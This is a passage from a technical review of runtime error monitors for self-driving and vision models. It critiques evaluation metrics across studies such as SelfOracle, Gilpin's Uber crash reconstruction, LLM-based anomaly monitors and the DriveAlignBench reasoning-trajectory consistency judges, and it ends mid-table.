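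recall = q / (q + (1 − q) × e)

With an error rate of 6.3% and equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, recall is 94%, consistent with the experiment. If only one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, recall falls to 14%, even though the detector still separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. Unfamiliar objects are presumably even rarer on an ordinary drive, so most errors would involve familiar things.

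Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios and found that they ranked differently for novelty than for errors. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the model's usual internal values, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for novelty.

Even the training data are not entirely within a model's scope. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A novelty detector would still treat those images as examples of normal input. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified images before fitting Outside-the-Box, its average recall for errors rose from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at about 68%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also scores monitors by the model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term differently. It calls an input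 "out-of-model-scope" when the model's internal state lacks the features its answer should be based on, whether or not the answer is right.

The argument applies only partly to the road images. A segmentation model that has no label for a sleigh must mislabel it, so flagging the sleigh is never a false alarm by Guérin and colleagues' definition. The argument applies fully to familiar classes, because Fishyscapes counts all their pixels as normal, including those that the model mislabels. If the model mistakes a pedestrian for a pole and the monitor flags the error, the benchmark records a false alarm.

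An error can also be harmless. A car that mistakes a tiger for a person will presumably brake, but one that mistakes a sleigh for road may not, and the novelty labels don't distinguish the two cases.

Blum and colleagues ran a separate test on mislabelled pixels, using photographs of foggy and otherwise difficult streets. On their main measure, where guessing scores 0, the model's own confidence scored 43.6 and the Dirichlet monitor 29.7. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the Dirichlet monitor's model was trained differently and made different errors. On the unusual objects in Lost and Found, the Dirichlet monitor had scored far higher than the model's confidence. The test could not include the extra class, because labelling a familiar object "other" is itself an error.

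### Novelty as a warning

One can defend novelty as the best available substitute. Blum and colleagues chose it because nobody can label how uncertain a model ought to be, and Naveed and colleagues note that true labels are often missing once a model is in use. Guérin and colleagues answer that these problems don't justify scoring a monitor on novelty. Researchers who test a monitor have labelled data and can run the model to see where it fails.

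Novelty labels remain valid for every model trained on the same classes, whereas researchers have to work out error labels again for each model and after each retraining. But reusing novelty labels saves little effort where the true labels already exist.

A better defence is that novelty may warn of errors well enough in practice. The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues allows a test of this, because it included an out-of-distribution monitor and one based on the model's internals, and images with and without artificial damage. Converted into recall and false alarm rates, some of their results are:

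| Images | Model wrong | Novelty monitor: recall | Novelty monitor: false alarms | Internal monitor: recall | Internal monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Slightly out of focus | 25% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In every row, the novelty monitor rejected correctly processed images about as often as incorrectly processed ones. The same was true of all 15 combinations of damage and severity that Dario and colleagues tried, where the precision of its alarms was never more than about one percentage point above the model's error rate. The monitor detected that conditions had changed, but did not identify which images the model would get wrong.

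Such a warning is useful if the new conditions cause many errors. Under heavy noise, rejecting everything was reasonable because the model failed on four images in five. In heavy fog, the model was right on 71% of the images, but the monitor discarded nearly all of them.

The share of the novelty monitor's alarms that are correct also depends on how often conditions change. If half of the images had heavy noise and the rest were undamaged, 72% of its alarms would be correct, compared with an overall error rate of 51%. If one image in a hundred had heavy noise, only 24% of its alarms would be correct, compared with an error rate of 21%.

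By contrast, the internal monitor did better than the novelty monitor on undamaged images but caught only 6% of the errors under heavy noise, perhaps because the noise disturbed the internal values it relies on. Testing only on familiar images would not have revealed this weakness, even with every error labelled. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the novelty monitor first, then running the internal monitor on the images the novelty monitor accepts.

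Guérin and colleagues likewise want tests of error detection to include unfamiliar inputs, which they say few tests do. Researchers could relabel existing road images for this purpose. They could run a segmentation model on RoadObstacle21 and ordinary street scenes, then mark every place where the model labels an obstacle as road, whether the obstacle is a sleigh or a pedestrian. The marking would have to be repeated for each new model, but a program could do it from the existing outlines.

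## Failures staged in simulation and on a test track

Testing a model on a photograph can show that it labels a sleigh as road, but not whether the car would then hit the sleigh. To find out, researchers have to let the car keep driving, which they do in a simulator or with a small vehicle on a closed track. In both settings, they can also arrange the conditions that lead to a failure.

### One crash, reconstructed

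On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary crash report, which Gilpin quotes, radar and LiDAR registered the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. The software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour. The safety driver was supposed to intervene, but the car could not alert her, and she was not paying attention.

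At 43 mph, a car covers about 115 metres in 6 seconds and 25 metres in 1.3 seconds. A hard stop from that speed takes roughly 26 metres, so a monitor would have been most useful in the first few seconds, while the labels were still changing.

Gilpin and her colleagues rebuilt the scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and fed three descriptions to her monitors:

- The LiDAR data came from the simulator. CARLA could not show a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin added noise by hand to make the detected object as long as a bicycle.
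- She set the vision labels by hand, so that they switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.
- The car's own state showed it moving fast and straight ahead for the previous 10 seconds.

The vision monitor flagged the changing labels as unreasonable. The LiDAR monitor rated its input reasonable and recommended avoiding a large moving object, while the monitor for the car's controls reported no reason not to proceed. The explanation synthesizer, which resolves such conflicts, favoured the LiDAR monitor's output and concluded that "the best option is to veer and slow down", because the car was going too fast to stop suddenly. Whether this was good advice depends on when it was given. With 115 metres to go, even gentle braking would have stopped the car in time.

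Gilpin wanted to confirm that her system could detect the inconsistency and explain it in terms similar to Uber's account. It did both, which shows that its parts work together and that such an explanation is possible. But she knew the answer when she built the case, and she typed in the contradictory labels that the vision monitor then flagged. She also regards failed communication between the car's parts as the root cause of the crash, but the passage she quotes from the report describes an automatic brake that Uber had switched off, so a better explanation would not have helped unless something acted on it.

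One case provides almost no evidence about recall, since a monitor that caught only 5% of such crashes would have a 5% chance of passing this test. The reconstruction also can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate, because it includes no uneventful drives. That rate could well be high. If a car's vision labels also change over parked vans and distant signs, a monitor that flags changing labels will raise false alarms throughout ordinary drives.

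### Coloured cones and the rules a monitor learns

Gilpin also tested a monitor on a physical vehicle, a radio-controlled racing car with a stereo camera. In a basement at MIT, she set out red, yellow and green cones four feet apart to stand for successive states of a traffic light. The car drove past them and logged an error whenever the colours came in an order its rules did not allow.

The purpose was to see whether the monitor could learn new rules from its log. There were 15 sequences of cones, and the car drove each one three times, for 45 tests in total. Five sequences were normal, five contained an isolated error, and five repeated the same error. The program was supposed to add a rule only for the repeated errors, and it did. In the log that Gilpin prints, red appears directly after green more than once, and the program writes a rule that accepts this order. (Her text describes the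 new rule as green after yellow.)

This is a dangerous way to learn, because events that happen repeatedly aren't necessarily safe. A traffic light that jumps from green to red is probably broken, and a broken light repeats its fault in every cycle, so the monitor would treat the fault as normal by the second cycle. It would also learn to accept the car's own mistakes when a systematic fault in the planner repeats them.

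Gilpin's program has one safeguard. A ready-made tool scores the wording of each explanation from very negative to very positive, and the program makes a rule only if the score is neutral or positive. But the tool scores "I saw a car run a red light" as neutral and "I saw a yellow light and nothing good happened" as positive. Gilpin recognises the problem and says that a person would have to check the rules in any real application. She gives the example of a car that repeatedly detects emergency vehicles driving through red lights and must not learn that it may do so too.

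### SelfOracle

Any monitor that learns what is normal from data makes some version of this assumption, which is safer if someone has made sure that the data contain only good driving. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues did this in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) for SelfOracle, a monitor for neural networks that steer a car by camera.

SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. An autoencoder learns to do this well for images like those in its training data and does it badly for others. The researchers drove 10 laps on each of three simulated tracks in good conditions and trained the autoencoder on the images. For each image *x* and its reconstruction *x′*, the reconstruction error is the average squared difference between their values over all pixels and colour channels:

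e = mean of (x − x′)²

SelfOracle then needs a threshold above which to raise an alarm. If the differences for single pixels follow bell curves, the average of their squares approximately follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers with two parameters, α and β. The researchers fit this curve to the errors on the training images and choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε. The threshold θ is the error that a normal image exceeds with probability ε:

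θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

Here F is the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that an error is no larger than a given value. In one example, α is 15 and β is 392, so the average error is α/β, or about 0.038. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065, so an image counts as abnormal when its error is 1.7 times the average. SelfOracle averages the error over several recent images before comparing it with the threshold, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

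To provoke failures, the researchers added rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle to the simulator of Udacity, an online education company. Three driving networks each completed two laps of every track in eight conditions, one normal and seven altered, for a total of 72 simulations. The effects grew and faded over 60 seconds. The simulator recorded every time the car left the road or hit something.

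An alarm counted as a hit only if it came within a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the mishap, to leave time for a response. The table gives results for several versions of SelfOracle and for DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each image with a sample of training images.

| Monitor and chosen false alarm rate | Recall | False alarm rate, altered conditions | Precision, altered conditions | False alarm rate, normal conditions |
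|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 5% | 77% | 12% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder, 1% | 56% | 5% | 32% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder, 5% | 72% | 11% | 30% | 5.2% |
| Next-image predictor, 5% | 10% | 1% | 32% | 0% |
| DeepRoad, 5% | 33% | 10% | 12% | 5.4% |

In their introduction, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues pair the 77% recall with a 1% false alarm rate in normal driving, but no row of their results has both. The setting that caught 77% of mishaps had a 4.6% false alarm rate in normal driving, or nearly one false alarm a minute with three-second windows. The stricter setting reduces this to about two an hour but misses almost half of the mishaps.

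The fourth monitor, which predicts each image from the ones before it, had the highest average precision but caught only a tenth of mishaps at the threshold the method set for it. Average precision covers all thresholds, but a car has to use a single one, so a monitor can score well and still be nearly useless on the road.

SelfOracle's results look much better than those of the out-of-distribution monitor in the runway experiment, whose alarms were close to random. Much of the difference is probably due to how the failures arose. The SelfOracle researchers trained the driving networks until they completed their laps in normal conditions without a mishap. Every failure in the test therefore happened in weather or light that the network had not been trained on, and SelfOracle detects unfamiliar images. The test included no crashes on a clear day, so it doesn't show how many of those SelfOracle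 would catch.

The timing of the alarms also suggests that SelfOracle may have been responding more to the heavy rain than to the approaching crash. Its scores hardly fell even 6 seconds before a crash, although crashes should be harder to predict from further ahead. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the tracks contained so many abnormal features throughout.

### Monitors that learn from simulated crashes

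Later monitors draw on more than the camera image. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites two that Stocco helped develop. One uses maps of what the driving network attends to, and the other, from 2025, forecasts safety measures over time.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, trained a monitor on crashes. They ran Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in the CARLA simulator. The monitor reads the messages that Apollo's parts exchange, such as detected obstacles, predicted movements, the planned path and steering commands. It uses them to estimate the risk of a collision within a set number of seconds. The simulator records whether a collision followed, and these records serve as the correct answers during training.

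This addresses the weakness in SelfOracle's test. Cheng and colleagues argue that a crash can result from how several parts interact even when no single input looks abnormal, and a monitor that reads the messages might detect this. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor's recall was 37.8 percentage points higher than that of the best competing monitor in one setting and 29.8 points higher in another. Its median warning times were 4.2 and 2.8 seconds.

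Their second idea is to use the monitor's mistakes to choose which simulations to run next. A search program looks for situations that the current monitor misjudges, runs variations of them, and adds the results to the training data. With the same amount of simulation, this gave an F1 up to 13.2 points higher on previously missed dangers than choosing situations at random or searching for collisions. A search for collisions tends to keep finding the same few kinds of crash, including ones that the monitor already predicts.

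However, the search can only vary the values that researchers made adjustable, such as the other vehicles' starting positions and speeds. It cannot find a danger that depends on something else, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

### Traffic lights on a truck

Some failures occur when familiar objects appear in unusual combinations. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such scenes semantic anomalies. Tesla drivers, for example, have reported their cars mistaking switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck for working ones, and braking for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In both cases the car recognises the object but not its role in the scene.

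Their monitor works much like Gilpin's, with a language model in place of the commonsense database. Twice a second, an object detector lists the things and places in the camera image, such as a traffic light on a truck. The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in 2022, then reasons step by step about whether anything on the list could confuse a self-driving car.

Elhafsi and colleagues built 69 scenes by hand in CARLA. Twenty were ordinary encounters with stop signs or traffic lights. In the others, the car passed a stop sign on a billboard (16 scenes), a truck carrying a traffic light (18), or an aeroplane, boat, elephant, robot or train in the next lane (15). They ran the monitor on the detector's descriptions and then on true descriptions taken from the simulator.

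| Scenes | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall, true descriptions | False alarm rate, true descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | none to find | 9% | none to find | 3% |
| Ordinary traffic lights | none to find | 46% | none to find | 15% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% | 14% | 100% | 4% |
| Traffic light on a truck | 84% | 20% | 100% | 6% |
| Strange object | 100% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
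| All | 92% | 22% | 100% | 8% |

Recall was measured per anomaly, but the false alarm rate was measured per image. One alarm at any point while an anomaly was in view counted as a hit, whereas every image without an anomaly was a chance for a false alarm. This makes high recall easier to achieve. For example, if an anomaly stays in view for 5 seconds, or 10 images, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of images would catch 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%, of anomalies, the same as the score in the table.

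That calculation is too pessimistic, because real alarms come in clusters. Elhafsi and colleagues also tried a monitor that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary scenes. It had almost the same false alarm rate, 21%, but caught only 48% of the anomalies, so the language model evidently performed better than chance. Still, at two images a second, a false alarm rate of 22% means one false alarm every two or three seconds. Even with perfect descriptions, there would be one about every six seconds.

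The language model did much worse at catching the detector's own mistakes. It raised an alarm only 9% of the time when the detector misidentified an object in an ordinary scene, compared with 42% when nothing was wrong. SCOD, a monitor that estimates the detector's uncertainty, caught 80% of these mistakes with a false alarm rate of 46%. The language model receives only the description, so, like Gilpin's caption monitor, it can miss errors that produce a plausible description. Elhafsi and colleagues recommend using the two kinds of monitor together.

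A second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, shows that failures can occur without an odd scene. The arm had to put blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects chosen to look like a block or bowl and 16% of the others, and its flags agreed well with human judgement. But the arm failed in about 30% of attempts even with no extra object present, often by reaching repeatedly for empty space, and no description of the table would have predicted those failures.

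Language models were slow as well as prone to false alarms. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the stop-sign and traffic-light scenes to test a faster monitor, which converts each observation into a list of numbers and compares it with stored examples of ordinary signs and lights. Using the detector's text descriptions, the monitor was no more accurate than GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reasoned about the images step by step, so the researchers also tried comparing the images directly. Yu and colleagues, who also used language models as monitors, took their cases from a driving model's real outputs, so they did not have to guess what might confuse it.

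### How far simulated failures match real ones

Simulated images may also lower a monitor's score on true descriptions. Elhafsi and colleagues trace most of the monitor's mistakes to the object detector, which was trained on photographs and sometimes detected nonexistent billboards in CARLA. They suspect that the simulated lighting caused these errors, in which case the monitor might do better on a real road. For most monitors, nobody knows whether the simulator raises or lowers the score, and Rahmani and colleagues list this gap among the field's open problems.

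*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared driving failures in simulation and on a physical track. The researchers used a Donkey Car, a self-driving model car at one-sixteenth scale, on an 11-metre indoor track, and built a copy of both in a simulator. In each environment, they trained the same three types of driving network as in the SelfOracle study. All the networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then distorted the camera images during driving with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths. They ran one lap in each environment for every combination of network, effect and strength.

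| Result of the lap | Simulator | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track and recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 |

The totals for the two environments are fairly similar, but many individual tests had different results. Of the 285 combinations, 58% had equally severe results in both environments, 27% had worse results for the model car, and 15% had worse results in the simulator. The simulator was especially misleading in tests of brightness and contrast, where the networks completed 18 of 45 laps in the simulator and only 7 on the real track.

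Deliberate attacks on the network had the opposite result. The researchers added a faint pattern to the images, calculated to push the steering one way. In 16 of 36 tests, this did more damage in the simulator than on the track, and it never did less. They think the noise in real images disrupts the pattern. A simulator can therefore make a car look safer or more fragile than it is, depending on the threat.

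These figures have three limitations. The fog and blur were digital effects in both environments, so the study does not compare simulated fog with real fog. Each environment also had its own trained networks. Finally, some of the mismatches may be due to chance, because each combination was tested for only one lap and the same car might stay on the track one time and leave it the next.

*Mind the Gap!* compares failures rather than monitors, but one of its experiments comes close to testing a monitor. The researchers took 86 tests that the car had passed in the simulator and checked whether the network's uncertainty during those laps could predict the result on the real track, where the model car failed 25 of them. Flagging every test with uncertainty above a fixed level flagged 21 of the 25 failures and 21 of the 61 passes, a recall of 84% and a false alarm rate of 34%. Stocco and colleagues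 report 5% missed serious failures, but that figure is four missed failures as a share of all 86 tests. Those four are 19% of the 21 serious failures.

Uncertainty was also generally higher on the real car than in the simulator, even in normal driving. A monitor with a threshold set to flag 5% of normal simulated images will therefore probably flag more than 5% of normal real ones.

One approach is to build simulations from recordings of real drives. Stocco and colleagues mention SurfelGAN, a Waymo technique that generates realistic sensor data without anyone modelling the scene by hand. They used a related method to make simulated images look like photographs of their track. A network trained on the converted images could locate the real car with an average error of about 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the track's width, so the conversion kept the details needed for this task.

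Realistic images close only part of the gap between simulation and reality. Stocco and colleagues also attribute the gap to the delay between a steering command and the wheels' response, the friction of the floor and the charge in the battery. They also suggest running each test in several simulators with different weaknesses, and *SimFusion* (2026) is a recent example of testing with simulators of differing fidelity. Reconstructed drives would make it easy to test the monitor itself without staging a crash. Researchers could run it on a recording of an uneventful drive and on the reconstruction of the same drive, then compare the false alarm rates.

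### Why researchers simulate anyway

Staging is often the only way to collect dangerous failures. The SelfOracle study recorded 765 crashes and departures from the road without anyone being hurt. Based on Kalra and Paddock's figures for reported crashes by human drivers, collecting that many on public roads would take about 400 million miles of driving.

The simulator also records whether the car crashes, because it lets the car drive on. With road data, somebody has to decide whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not braked. The simulator also stores the position of every object, which let Elhafsi and colleagues replace the detector's descriptions with true ones and find out which component was at fault.

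Finally, researchers can repeat a simulated drive and change one thing, such as running the same lap with and without rain to see whether the rain caused the crash. They can also run the same lap a hundred times to see how often the car crashes by chance. Each test on the model car's track took about five minutes, and a test on a full-sized track would take longer and put a vehicle at risk.

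## Errors collected from running driving and captioning models

The crashes in the SelfOracle study came from real driving networks, but only after the researchers had added rain, snow and fog. A test set can also consist of natural errors, which a running system makes without anyone altering its output or provoking a failure. Natural errors are more like those that occur in use than inserted or staged errors are. However, researchers can't control how many they get or how varied they are, and somebody has to decide which outputs are wrong.

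### 150 plans from Alpamayo

Yu and colleagues built DriveAlignBench from the outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, which they ran in AlpaSim, a simulator whose 3D scenes come from recordings of real drives. The set contains 150 pairs, each with a piece of written reasoning and a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

The researchers selected the pairs for variety. They first chose scenes to cover 40 categories, then favoured runs in which the model's output contained a kind of stated decision or reason that was not yet in the set. They sampled at random only when they found no new kinds. The set therefore does not have realistic proportions, and the researchers say that their error rates describe the benchmark and not ordinary driving.

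Two of the researchers labelled the pairs. They called reasoning reliable if the camera images support its claims, the manoeuvre it proposes is safe in the actual scene, and the reason given justifies the manoeuvre. They judged this without looking at the trajectory. They also labelled whether the trajectory does what the reasoning announces, and whether driving it would create a hazard, regardless of the reasoning. Both researchers labelled 20 pairs to settle the criteria. One then labelled the rest, and the other checked 10 of these, agreeing on 9 of the 10 reliability labels and on all the labels of the other two kinds.

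By these labels, 100 of the 150 pieces of reasoning were reliable, but the share varied widely by decision. It was 61 of 75 for keeping in lane and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 10 for accelerating to overtake. Alpamayo evidently does worst when the decision depends on which lane something is in or whether a gap is free. Since the researchers looked for variety, lane changes are probably more common in the set than on the road, which would make the model look less reliable than it is on an ordinary drive.

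The researchers then tested their monitors only on the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning. This makes sense for a monitor that compares the trajectory with the reasoning, because a trajectory that departs from bad reasoning may be the better one. But 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set are in the 50 pairs left out. Nobody removes such pairs when a monitor runs in a car, and the monitors' recall on them is unknown.

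### Comparing a sentence with a path

An inconsistency monitor has to compare words such as "nudge left" with a list of positions. Yu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

- The rule-based monitor turns both into labels from a fixed list. It looks up the words in a dictionary of 200 phrases and derives the trajectory's labels from its speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every announced manoeuvre appears in the trajectory in the right order.
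- The ego-frame monitor gives the reasoning and the car's planned positions to a judge, usually a large language model. The judge scores their consistency from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The positions are relative to a straight line in the direction the car is facing at the start.
- The lane-aware monitor gives the judge the same information and adds the trajectory's position relative to the lane.

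To obtain the lane position, the lane-aware monitor takes the possible routes from a detailed road map and picks the one that the trajectory follows most closely:

best route = the route with the smallest sum of eₖ²

Here eₖ is the sideways distance from the centre of the lane to the k-th point of the trajectory. The judge receives these distances and how they change.

One pair shows why measuring from the lane centre helps. Alpamayo wrote that the car should nudge left because a bin was sticking out into its lane. The trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the ego-frame monitor flagged a contradiction. But the road curved to the right. Relative to the lane centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as Alpamayo had said it should, and the lane-aware monitor accepted the pair.

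The table shows four judges' recall and false alarm rates for inconsistency, calculated from the counts. The model Jev 1.14 returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

| Judge | Recall, ego-frame | False alarm rate, ego-frame | Recall, lane-aware | False alarm rate, lane-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85% | 38% | 88% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% | 22% | 81% | 9% |
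| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 20% | 81% | 5% |
| Jev 1.14 | 81% | 38% | 88% | 30% |

The rule-based monitor had a recall of 35% and a false alarm rate of 18%. Lane information mostly reduced false alarms. Across the four judges, it corrected false alarms on 21 different pairs, and in 16 of these the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre. Adding lane information also made more difference than the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, got a higher F1 with lane information than Opus 5.5 did without it. The researchers also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to the new information, which may explain some of the improvement.

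Some of the remaining mistakes come from reading the words too literally. For example, Qwen rejected a plan to stop because the nearly stationary car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. Others occur because the judge has no information about other vehicles. If the reasoning is "keep distance to the lead vehicle", the judge has only the car's own speed to estimate whether the gap is closing.

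Most of these judges are also too slow to check every plan. Alpamayo makes ten plans a second, and DeepSeek typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one with lane information, so it could check about one plan in 38. Jev needed about a tenth of a second, but had the highest false alarm rate of the lane-aware monitors. For Qwen, on the 92 pairs with enough earlier plans, waiting for two alarms in a row raised precision from 58% to 88% and lowered recall from 88% to 60%.

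### From inconsistent plans to unsafe ones

The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 raised 25 alarms over the 100 pairs. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones, a recall of 78% and a false alarm rate of 20% for danger. On average, 25 random alarms would catch about two of the nine unsafe trajectories, and they would catch seven or more less than once in a thousand tries, so the monitor's alarms are informative about danger even on this small sample.

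With lane information, all four judges caught the same seven unsafe trajectories. The other two are consistent with the driving model's reasoning, so even a perfect detector of inconsistency would miss them. Catching them requires a monitor that checks for something other than inconsistency.

Yu and colleagues also tested SelfOracle, which flags unfamiliar images. Its variational version had detected 77% of mishaps in SelfOracle's own test, but it detected none of the nine unsafe trajectories in this one. The simple version detected three, with 16 false alarms. This is roughly what one would expect if SelfOracle responds to strange weather, since Alpamayo made these mistakes without anyone having degraded the camera images.

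SelfOracle had an unintended advantage in simulation that it would not have on a real road. AlpaSim's images become distorted when the car leaves the path of the original recording, so a monitor that looks for odd images can detect that the car has strayed. However, the researchers adapted SelfOracle to the new simulator themselves, and they caution that it may work differently in its original setting. A simple rule that raises an alarm when the car could reach any road user within the next two seconds caught four of the nine, with 33 false alarms.

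### Fifteen hand-picked dangers

Nine unsafe trajectories are too few for a firm estimate, so Yu and colleagues looked for more. They ran Alpamayo in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and selected 19 pairs with reliable reasoning and an unsafe trajectory. After the two annotators discussed their disagreements, 15 pairs remained, 10 inconsistent and 5 consistent.

On this challenge set, the lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 flagged 7 of the 15. A fall from 78% to 47% looks like evidence that the monitor fails when the scenes get harder, but the numbers are too small to show it. Fisher's exact test asks how easily chance alone could produce such a split. There are 24 unsafe trajectories in the two sets together, and the monitor flagged 14. If it is equally good on both sets, the probability that exactly k of the 14 alarms fall on the nine cases in the main set is:

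P(k) = C(9, k) × C(15, 14 − k) / C(24, 14)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For k = 7 this is 0.118. Adding the probabilities of all the other splits that are no more likely gives p = 0.21. An equally good monitor would therefore show a difference this striking about one time in five.

Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. The 95% interval for recall is 45% to 94% on the main set and 25% to 70% on the challenge set. If the true values were 78% and 47%, researchers would need about 35 to 40 unsafe cases in each set to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

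The mix of cases also explains part of the fall. Only 10 of the 15 trajectories contradict the reasoning, compared with 7 of 9 in the main set, so a perfect inconsistency detector would have scored 67%.

The challenge set has no safe trajectories, so it can't measure false alarm rates. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 15 out of 15, which makes it risky to rank monitors by this set. Jev scored highest among the lane-aware monitors, with 10 of 15, but it had also flagged 38 of the 91 safe trajectories in the main set, about twice as many as Opus 5.5. Its higher score may only mean that it raises alarms more readily. Keeping some safe plans from the same 117 scenes could have made the comparison fair.

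It was even uncertain which cases belonged in the set. The two annotators agreed on only 13 of the 19 candidates' reliability labels (68%). They agreed more often on consistency (14 of 18) and safety (17 of 18), leaving out cases where either was unsure. In the main benchmark, 67% of all reasoning counted as reliable, so an annotator who called two thirds of the candidates reliable without looking at them would have agreed about as often. This comparison is rough because hazardous scenes may be harder to judge, but it makes the 9 out of 10 agreement on the main set seem less reassuring.

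### Detectors that miss people

Labelling errors takes much less work when a dataset already includes the correct answers. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied how a detector overlooks people by running YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on photographs from COCO, in which annotators had drawn a box around each person. A program compared these boxes with the detector's and labelled a photograph unsafe if any person had no matching box. Two boxes matched if their overlap was at least half of the total area they covered.

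This produced far more natural errors than hand labelling could. The researchers used about 64,000 photographs for training and tuning and 2,693 for testing. With so many examples, a monitor can learn directly from the detector's mistakes instead of learning only what is normal.

Their monitor takes the detector's internal values and a description of the same photograph from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It turns each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists, treating a large angle as a sign that the detector has missed somebody. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejects about 5% of safe photographs, and measured the share of people the detector found in the photographs the monitor accepted.

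| Photographs | No monitor | Best novelty monitor | Learned from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (COCO) | 64.3% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| Average of six unusual kinds | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The novelty monitors were almost useless on ordinary photographs. Three of them scored between 52% and 54% at telling safe photographs from unsafe ones, where guessing scores 50%, while the new monitor scored 93%. This agrees with Guérin and colleagues' argument that a detector often fails on familiar inputs. The novelty monitors did better on sketches, where the strangeness of the picture probably causes the failure.

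Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only the new monitor used labelled errors. A fairer baseline, which used the same labels and the same two sources but replaced the angle with an ordinary small network, reached 83.7%. A network trained on the same labels with DINO's description alone reached 69.1%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the labelled errors and the combination of sources.

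The gain was also much smaller for unusual photographs. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and unusual photographs, but its results show an average of 34% for the unusual ones.

The definition of an error also affects these scores. A photograph counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person, however far away. The test photographs contain four people on average. If the detector finds each person with a probability of 64% and its misses are independent, it finds all four only 17% of the time. Crowded photographs are therefore nearly always unsafe, so a monitor could score well by recognising crowds. Testing a program that only counts the detected people would show how well this strategy works. In a car, a label that considered only people near the planned path would be more useful, and COCO's photographs are not driving scenes anyway.

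### Choosing the cases a model got wrong

Errors make up only a small share of a large set of ordinary cases, so researchers often select the cases where a model failed and report results on those. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a monitor that also corrects Alpamayo 1.5. The monitor estimates, word by word, how likely the reasoning is to end up correct. When the estimate falls too low, the monitor steers the model towards words that make a correct ending more likely.

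In a test on 730 examples, the monitor flagged 86% of incorrect reasoning and 10% of correct reasoning, as labeled by the language model Claude Opus 5. To check these labels, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label 100 random scenes. By its labels, the monitor caught 71% of the errors. Because the monitor was trained on a language model's labels, some of its apparent skill may come from predicting how that model would label an example.

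They then let the car drive through 888 simulated clips, with and without steering. They reported that steering reduced the average maximum distance from the path of the original recording by 5.9% across all the clips, and by 11.5% on a "challenging subset", the 300 clips on which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from that path.

This way of choosing clips exaggerates improvement because of regression to the mean. Suppose the unsteered car strays in half of all attempts on each of 100 clips. In one run, it strays on about 50, and these enter the subset. If the same car drives those 50 again, unchanged, it will stray on only about 25. Its errors seem to have halved, but only because the researchers selected its unlucky runs. The car will seem to get worse on the clips left out of the subset, which it happened to drive well the first time.

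The results have this pattern. One can work out the figures for the other 588 clips from those for the subset and the whole set:

| Clips | Greatest distance, unsteered | Greatest distance, steered | Collisions, unsteered | Collisions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging subset (300) | 67.3 m | 59.6 m | 46 | 32 |
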